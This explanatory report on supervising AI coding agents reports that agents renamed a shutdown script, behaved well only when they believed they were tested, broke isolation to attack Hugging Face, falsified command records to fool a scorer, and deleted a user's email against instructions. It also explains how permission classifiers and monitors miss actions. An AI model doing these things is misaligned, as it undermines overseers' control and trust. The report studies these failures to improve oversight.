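People still dispute whether "ambiguity" is the right word for it. Google DeepMind regards the behaviour as an accident risk, in which neither the user nor the model intends any harm. One critic objected that the instructions weren't very ambiguous, because if you tell someone to do a maths quiz and to let go of their pen if anyone tries to take it, you don't expect them to hide the pen. Another argued that a model is already reasoning in the way people worry about if it notices that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and that a clear instruction only outweighs this reasoning. A member of the Google DeepMind team answered that the reasoning may be limited to the task,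 and that the experiment is no longer evidence of a more general tendency.

I think the data rule out a strong survival drive in this environment but can't distinguish confusion from a strong preference for finishing the task. Researchers might be able to tell these two apart with a comprehension check, by showing the instructions to separate copies of the model and asking which instruction takes priority. If the copies reliably answer "the shutdown" and the model still renames the script, it probably didn't misunderstand.

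Gemini may also have thought the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Its reasoning considered this possibility in 33% of the non-compliant runs under the original instructions, and in 89% under the version that mentioned a possible shutdown. If the model thought it was solving a puzzle, its behaviour is poor evidence of how it would respond to a real shutdown.

### When the agent recognises a test

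An agent that recognises a rerun as a test may change its behaviour. If it behaves well only when watched, it could keep the leap-day test in every rerun and delete it in the next real session. OpenAI writes that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations on current models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it believes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

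An agent can mislead a supervisor even if it recognizes tests imperfectly. Suppose it identifies 80% of tests but mistakes 20% of real sessions for tests. It takes a shortcut in 30% of the sessions it believes are real and in none of the others. It will then take shortcuts in 6% of test sessions and 24% of real ones.

#### How well models can tell

Li and colleagues measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live system. They scored each transcript by the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. They then calculated how often an evaluation transcript scored higher than a real one, counting ties as half, so that guessing gives 0.50.

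Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model tested scored highest. Newer models have since come out in all three families and may well do better.

Some of this ability may reflect the choice of transcripts. Chats made up 76% of the evaluation transcripts but only 56% of the real ones, so simply labelling every chat an evaluation would score about 0.60. Li and colleagues identified two other sources of bias. Every judging model rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use, and which model was in the conversation accounted for 11% of the variation in scores for real transcripts. Questions that worked well for one model could also understate another's ability by up to 0.08, more than the gap between many of the models.

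The measurement shows whether a model can tell a test from real use when asked. Li and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on what the model notices unprompted, since a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice it otherwise. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test. A high score also doesn't show that a model ever thinks about tests during ordinary work, or that it would act differently if it did. Learning that requires comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use.

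#### Tests made from real sessions

If models recognise artificial tests, developers can build tests from real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI has a new model write the next response in a user's past conversation, much as in the company's comparison of Astra and Sol.

To find out whether these replays look real, the researchers had GPT-5.2 generate responses in real use, in replays and in conventional evaluations. Separate copies of the model then looked for signs of a test:

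| | Real use | Replays | Conventional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy classifies the session as an evaluation | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model's reasoning considers how it is being overseen | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

The copies often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. A supervisor who wants realistic reruns should therefore start with tasks from their own project's history and avoid anything that looks like a benchmark.

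Coding sessions are harder to replay because the agent's commands depend on files and servers that may have changed. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate each command's result. They gave the simulator the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these aids, the figure was only 11.6%. A more capable model might find differences that this one missed.

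If a model can't tell a replay from a real session, it can't be behaving well in replays just because it is being tested. This is a substantial advantage over conventional evaluations, but replays can still miss problems. A replay includes whatever signs of monitoring the original session had, so an agent that expects its real sessions to be checked will behave well in both. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have only about a 10% chance of including a case. The people or programs grading the replays also may not recognise deception if the model's reasoning doesn't reveal it.

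At least one forecast was also far too low. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one.

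Outsiders don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, consider public ones as a substitute. When the OpenAI team used a public collection from 2023 and 2024, its predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The comparison covers only chat, so it is unclear whether public data would work as well for coding agents.

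### Reading motive from the Hugging Face logs

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents separate exercises from a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym and intended them to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why.

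Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. This is far more evidence than most supervisors will have. But OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The inquiry's scope also excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how training had produced it.

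#### What the agents were after

In each exercise, an agent had to retrieve a piece of text, called a flag, by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. An estimated 30% to 40% of the exercises were impossible to complete that way. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any exercise, yet they went on to attack another company. An observer who saw only their actions might wonder why. They already had the answers, so the goal of a passing score doesn't seem to explain the attack.

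The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way, but OpenAI's version of the benchmark made no such check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Without access to the agents' reasoning, it would have been much harder to distinguish this motive from a general desire to break into systems.

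The agents' stated reasons were more mixed than this conclusion suggests. METR had a model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scorer for 97 agents, in solutions or other agents' transcripts for 89, and in credentials or shared infrastructure for 66. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail.

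Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the attack on Hugging Face. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that their actions were unintended, and METR found no case where an agent decided that the attack was part of its exercise. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But agents also received requests from one another, which they may have treated as instructions. An OpenAI researcher said that some training had taught agents to collaborate, but METR did not investigate this.

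Simple reward hacking doesn't explain everything either. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, to get information for the others. One of the investigators wrote an essay about this on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and a reader suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. That fits most of the behaviour, but an agent that sacrifices its own run isn't completing its own task. Several of these agents did reason, though, that they had little left to lose because they expected the scorer to fail them anyway.

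#### What they tried to hide

At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% falsified the recorded results of some commands. The cases METR found were small tests of the technique. In every case the investigators saw, the agents said they aimed to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

The agents mostly didn't alter their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. This makes the reasoning more credible evidence of motive, since an agent has little reason to disguise thoughts it believes nobody will check. But agents that expect their reasoning to be read might write something quite different.

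METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people. The clearest cases were harmless-sounding descriptions attached to malicious files. No agent in the transcripts alerted a human to what was happening, and only three to six considered it. Failing to report something isn't the same as hiding it, and some agents wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it.

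#### How sure the investigators were

METR calls its answers preliminary and is less confident in them than it would be for a simpler incident. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Sol made errors that took them some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

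About 5% of the agents were themselves running on Sol. METR did not notice Sol lying in its analysis but can't rule it out. Any such lies would probably make the agents look better than they were, so the finding that the agents rarely tried to deceive people is less certain than the finding that they tried to deceive the scorer. The records were also incomplete, and the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

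One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a version of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, commented that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and still taken credit for an independent investigation. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its editorial decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

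The next step would be to rerun the agents in a sealed environment after telling them that the scorer checks only the flag. If they mainly wanted to fool the scorer, they should lose interest in other systems, but if they wanted wider access for its own sake, they should keep trying to get it. METR couldn't run this test on about 95% of the agents, because they used an internal OpenAI research model that it couldn't query. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

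## Deciding what to permit and what to review

METR's investigators spent six days on a single incident, but a supervisor approving an invoice fix has only minutes. The supervisor can usually decide without knowing the agent's motive, because the decision depends on how likely the change is to be bad and how much damage a review would prevent.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a change is bad, d the share of bad changes that a review catches, and L the loss that the team avoids by catching one. A review then saves p × d × L on average. If it costs c, it is worth doing when

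p × d × L > c, or p > c / (d × L)

L leaves out any time the team would spend anyway. If a faulty invoice fix takes 42 hours to clean up after release and 2 hours to repair before it, L is 40 hours. For a ten-minute (1/6-hour) review that catches 80% of bad changes, the threshold is (1/6) / (0.8 × 40), or about 0.5%. The supervisor should review if more than about one change in 190 is bad.

The bound after zero failures then gives the number of clean tasks needed to be 95% confident that the agent is below the threshold:

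| Task | Length of review | Loss avoided | Threshold | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit that anyone can undo | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 21% | 13 |
| Ordinary merge | 10 minutes | 40 hours | 0.5% | About 575 |
| Production deployment | 30 minutes | 2,000 hours | 0.03% | About 9,600 |

A team that deploys 20 times a week would need more than nine years without a fault to justify skipping the deployment review, and no agent configuration is likely to last that long.

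The 95% standard is stricter than necessary for a supervisor who only wants to minimise the average cost. That supervisor can instead compare the average estimate of the failure rate with the threshold. Starting from a = b = 1, this estimate falls below 0.5% after about 190 clean tasks. Waiting for 575 adds some 385 reviews, or 64 hours of work, to guard against a lucky run.

A task counts as clean if nobody found a fault in it. If the reviews behind the record catch 80% of bad changes and nothing else reveals the rest, the supervisor needs about 720 clean tasks instead of 575. Stopping the reviews also cuts off most new evidence, which is a reason to keep some random checks.

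Reducing the loss from a bad deployment is often easier than waiting for a longer record. Suppose the team releases each deployment to 1% of customers first, and automatic checks catch 90% of faults at that stage. The average loss from a bad deployment falls from 2,000 hours to about 218, and the number of clean tasks needed falls from 9,600 to about 1,040. This assumes that reviewers are as good at catching the remaining faults as they are at catching faults in general, though the remaining ones may be subtler.

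### Permissions that widen with a record

An agent that can deploy software doesn't have to be allowed to. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, suggests asking what level of autonomy each task warrants and what verification would justify that level.

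For the agent that fixes invoices, the permissions might look like this:

| What the agent may do without prior review | Evidence needed first | Reason to withdraw the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read project files and propose changes | A short trial | It searches for passwords or opens files outside the project |
| Edit files on its own branch | About 13 clean tasks of the same type | Two suspect events within ten tasks |
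| Merge one type of fix, such as date handling | About 575 clean tasks of that type | One confirmed serious fault, or a new model or harness |
| Deploy to production | More than a record can supply, so a person approves each release | |

When an agent gets a new model or harness, its earlier record can still count in part. If the supervisor counts each old task as a fifth of a new one, 575 clean tasks count as 115, and the agent needs another 460 clean tasks to regain the permission. After one confirmed fault, the agent would need about 910 tasks in total, with no second fault, to meet the same standard.

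How many permissions a supervisor should withdraw depends on the agent's fault. An arithmetic error in date code is a reason to resume reviewing the agent's date fixes. If the agent deleted a failing test and left this out of its report, the supervisor should withdraw all its merge rights, because it could do the same in any kind of task.

Software has to enforce these limits. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security rules that developers write into an agent's instruction file. An automated classifier matched only 16.6% of them to a built-in control, and a comparison with human labels suggests the true share is lower. For example, no permission pattern can enforce "never commit secrets", because patterns don't inspect file contents.

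The agent also must not be able to widen its own permissions. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if a project's settings file specifies the mode that bypasses permission checks, Claude Code starts in manual mode instead. Without this protection, an agent that can edit project files could turn off the checks for the next session.

Written instructions help, but in one study Claude Code's restraint depended on a single sentence. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* describes the study, *Overeager Coding Agents*, which covered about 7,500 runs. When the researchers removed a sentence requiring the user's consent, the share of Claude Code runs that went beyond the request rose from 0% to 17.1%.

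Playtech also describes *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, in which three coding agents received 2,208 underspecified requests about servers and deployment. The agents broke at least one limit in 56% to 68% of runs. Most real requests are probably clearer, so these rates are a poor forecast for ordinary work. But they support separate permissions for infrastructure, where a wrong guess about which server the user meant can be hard to undo.

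### Why a record on small tasks doesn't carry over

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, let an AI agent called OpenClaw work on her real email account. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the software apparently lost the instruction to wait when it compressed the mail to fit the model's context window. The agent started deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop.

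If that explanation is right, more weeks on the small test inbox would not have helped, because it never triggered the fault. Yue wanted an agent that could suggest deletions but not make them. Read-only access to the mailbox would have prevented deletions whatever remained in the model's context.

A larger task can need review when a smaller one doesn't, even if the agent fails equally often on both. An agent that fails 0.4% of the time is just below the threshold for reviewing ordinary merges. If it fails as often on production deployments, failures take up an average of 8 hours per deployment, and a half-hour review would save more than 6 of those hours. The failure rate on deployments will probably be higher, since longer tasks fail more often.

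Small tasks may also never give the agent a chance to commit the fault that matters most. An agent that has never held a production password can't have misused one, so its clean record is no evidence that it would handle one safely.

A supervisor can collect better evidence by letting the agent work on the real task without the power to carry it out. For deployments, the agent would write the plan and a person would execute it, noting any step that needed correction. Fifty plans without a correction would put the rate of bad plans below about 6%. That limit is still far above the deployment threshold, so a person would still have to approve each deployment, but the supervisor would be measuring the right task. It is also safer to expand the agent's responsibilities or access one change at a time. If the agent gets a larger project and access to the payment system in the same week, the supervisor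 will find it harder to tell which change caused a fault.

### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the default was still to ask before each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn here lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

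Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish that experienced users watch more closely. Users who have turned off approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad command, which they could otherwise have rejected before it ran. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Many interruptions had nothing to do with a fault. 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

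The same study covers nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Under the threshold rule, complex work would usually get more human involvement than simple work, since it tends to fail more often and its failures are harder to repair. But approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

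Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. If the harness required approval only for those, a session of 500 calls would need about four approvals. However, a model estimated the 0.8% from the context around each call, and it can't always distinguish real actions from tests.

People also seem to put more thought into a few large decisions than into many small ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most commands are probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove people are inattentive. But nearly half of active terminal users had written rules that approve certain shell commands in advance, many broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

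### Replacing the prompt with a classifier

In auto mode, a classifier takes over most of these approvals. The agent can read files, search them and edit code inside the project without a check, because reading changes nothing and version control can undo an edit. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier unless a narrow rule already allows them.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Excluding the agent's text stops the agent from persuading the classifier that an action is safe or that the user has already agreed, and excluding tool results keeps out hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file. When the developers tried including both, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

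OpenAI found that monitors do better when they can read an agent's reasoning, but its monitors had a different job from the classifier's. They had to work out things like what had influenced an answer. The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised an action, and the user's own words are the best evidence of that.

The classifier works in two steps. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the same model looks again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic measured the error rates on three sets of actions:

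| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is most relevant to a supervisor because it comes from real sessions in which the agent overreached while trying to help. But it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous action in one session out of 1,000, and a team runs 500 sessions a day. On average, one such action would get through every two days without the classifier and about every 12 days with it.

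In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, and one past approval doesn't cover every similar action. A supervisor who widens permissions because people have always clicked "approve" can make the same mistake.

False blocks are common but usually do little harm. At a rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 such calls has a 33% chance of at least one false block. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call and usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

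#### People against the classifier

To compare the classifier with human approval, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

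The testers caught only six commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, a very small gain for so many prompts.

These results probably understate how well people can review an agent's actions. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a destructive command couldn't harm anything they cared about. They were also typical users, and a specialist protecting a production database might do much better. Anthropic itself wrote that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

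The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. And because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, the one for auto mode will be lower if the safety systems flag minor problems more readily there, even if serious harm is equally common. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

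### Reviewers who trust too much

Researchers outside Anthropic have found that people defer to AI even when it is wrong. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always answer "I don't know". They chose that answer far less often when they saw a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without the AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

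The experiments suggest that a confident report from an agent can make a reviewer less likely to check the work, and that telling reviewers to be careful may do little to change this. However, the participants were answering questions rather than reviewing code, and a reviewer who can run the tests has a better way to check.

Agents can influence professionals too. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. For each of four choices of method, the researchers secretly told the agent to favour one of two reasonable options, picked at random. The analysts followed the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if it had no influence. When the agent argued against the option an analyst already preferred, the analyst switched 60% of the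 time.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the experiment doesn't measure how often analysts would accept a bad method. More worryingly, 77% of them reused the agent's arguments in their explanations, and only 15% credited it. A supervisor who asks a developer to explain why a change is correct may therefore hear the agent's reasoning repeated and mistake it for a second opinion.

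A professor at Drexel University, quoted by Inc. Russia, warns that after months of reliable output, people get used to checks that rarely change anything. Human review also became less common at He and colleagues' company as output doubled.

Inattentive reviewing raises the threshold for review. If the ten-minute review of an ordinary merge catches 13.6% of bad changes instead of 80%, the threshold goes from 0.5% to 3.1%. Fewer changes then qualify for review, although the changes are no safer, because the reviews have become mostly a waste of time. The team should try to improve the reviews before it considers dropping them.

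A team can measure how well its reviews work by planting known faults in changes it won't release and counting how many the reviewers find. It can also choose reviewers who know the subject. In a separate study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that experts in a task's field succeeded more often and recovered from errors more easily, but coding skill did not have this effect. Someone from accounts who checks five sample totals may therefore review an invoice fix better than a programmer who skims the diff.

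### What monitoring costs developers

A trajectory also records the developer's behavior, which can include every question they asked, how long they took to answer the agent, which prompts they approved without reading and any password they pasted in by mistake. Planting faults to see whether reviewers catch them also produces a score for each reviewer. If managers use these records to rank people, developers have a reason to move their work to tools that nobody logs. The supervisor would then lose evidence about the agent too.

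False alarms take up developers' time too. Let f be the share of good changes that a review wrongly rejects, and w the work each of these wastes. The review is then worth doing only if

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × w

If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of good changes and each rejection wastes an hour, the threshold for an ordinary merge rises from 0.52% to 0.68%. If someone also has to spend a day writing an incident report, false alarms can easily take more time than the reviews.

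These drawbacks are one reason to keep less. The permission classifier works without the agent's reasoning or the output of its commands, and an alert for a forbidden action needs only the action. A smaller record exposes less if someone steals it, and developers are more likely to accept it. But privacy rules make the evidence harder to check. Anthropic could study autonomy across so many sessions because its tool protected users' privacy, but that protection also prevented its researchers from reading the underlying data to check the model's classifications.

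The argument for fuller records is that nobody knows in advance which details will matter. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by going back through old runs, and METR needed the agents' reasoning to work out why they had attacked Hugging Face. A random sample is a poor substitute when incidents are rare. If 10 of 10,000 sessions contain a serious incident and the supervisor keeps 5% of sessions at random, the supervisor has only a 40% chance of keeping even one of the 10.

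A supervisor can store more records than anyone routinely reads. For agents with access to production systems or customer data, the possible loss probably justifies storing full trajectories for several months, with a rule that people open them only after an alert or as part of a random check. For edits on a developer's own branch, it is usually enough to keep the diff, the test results and a list of commands.
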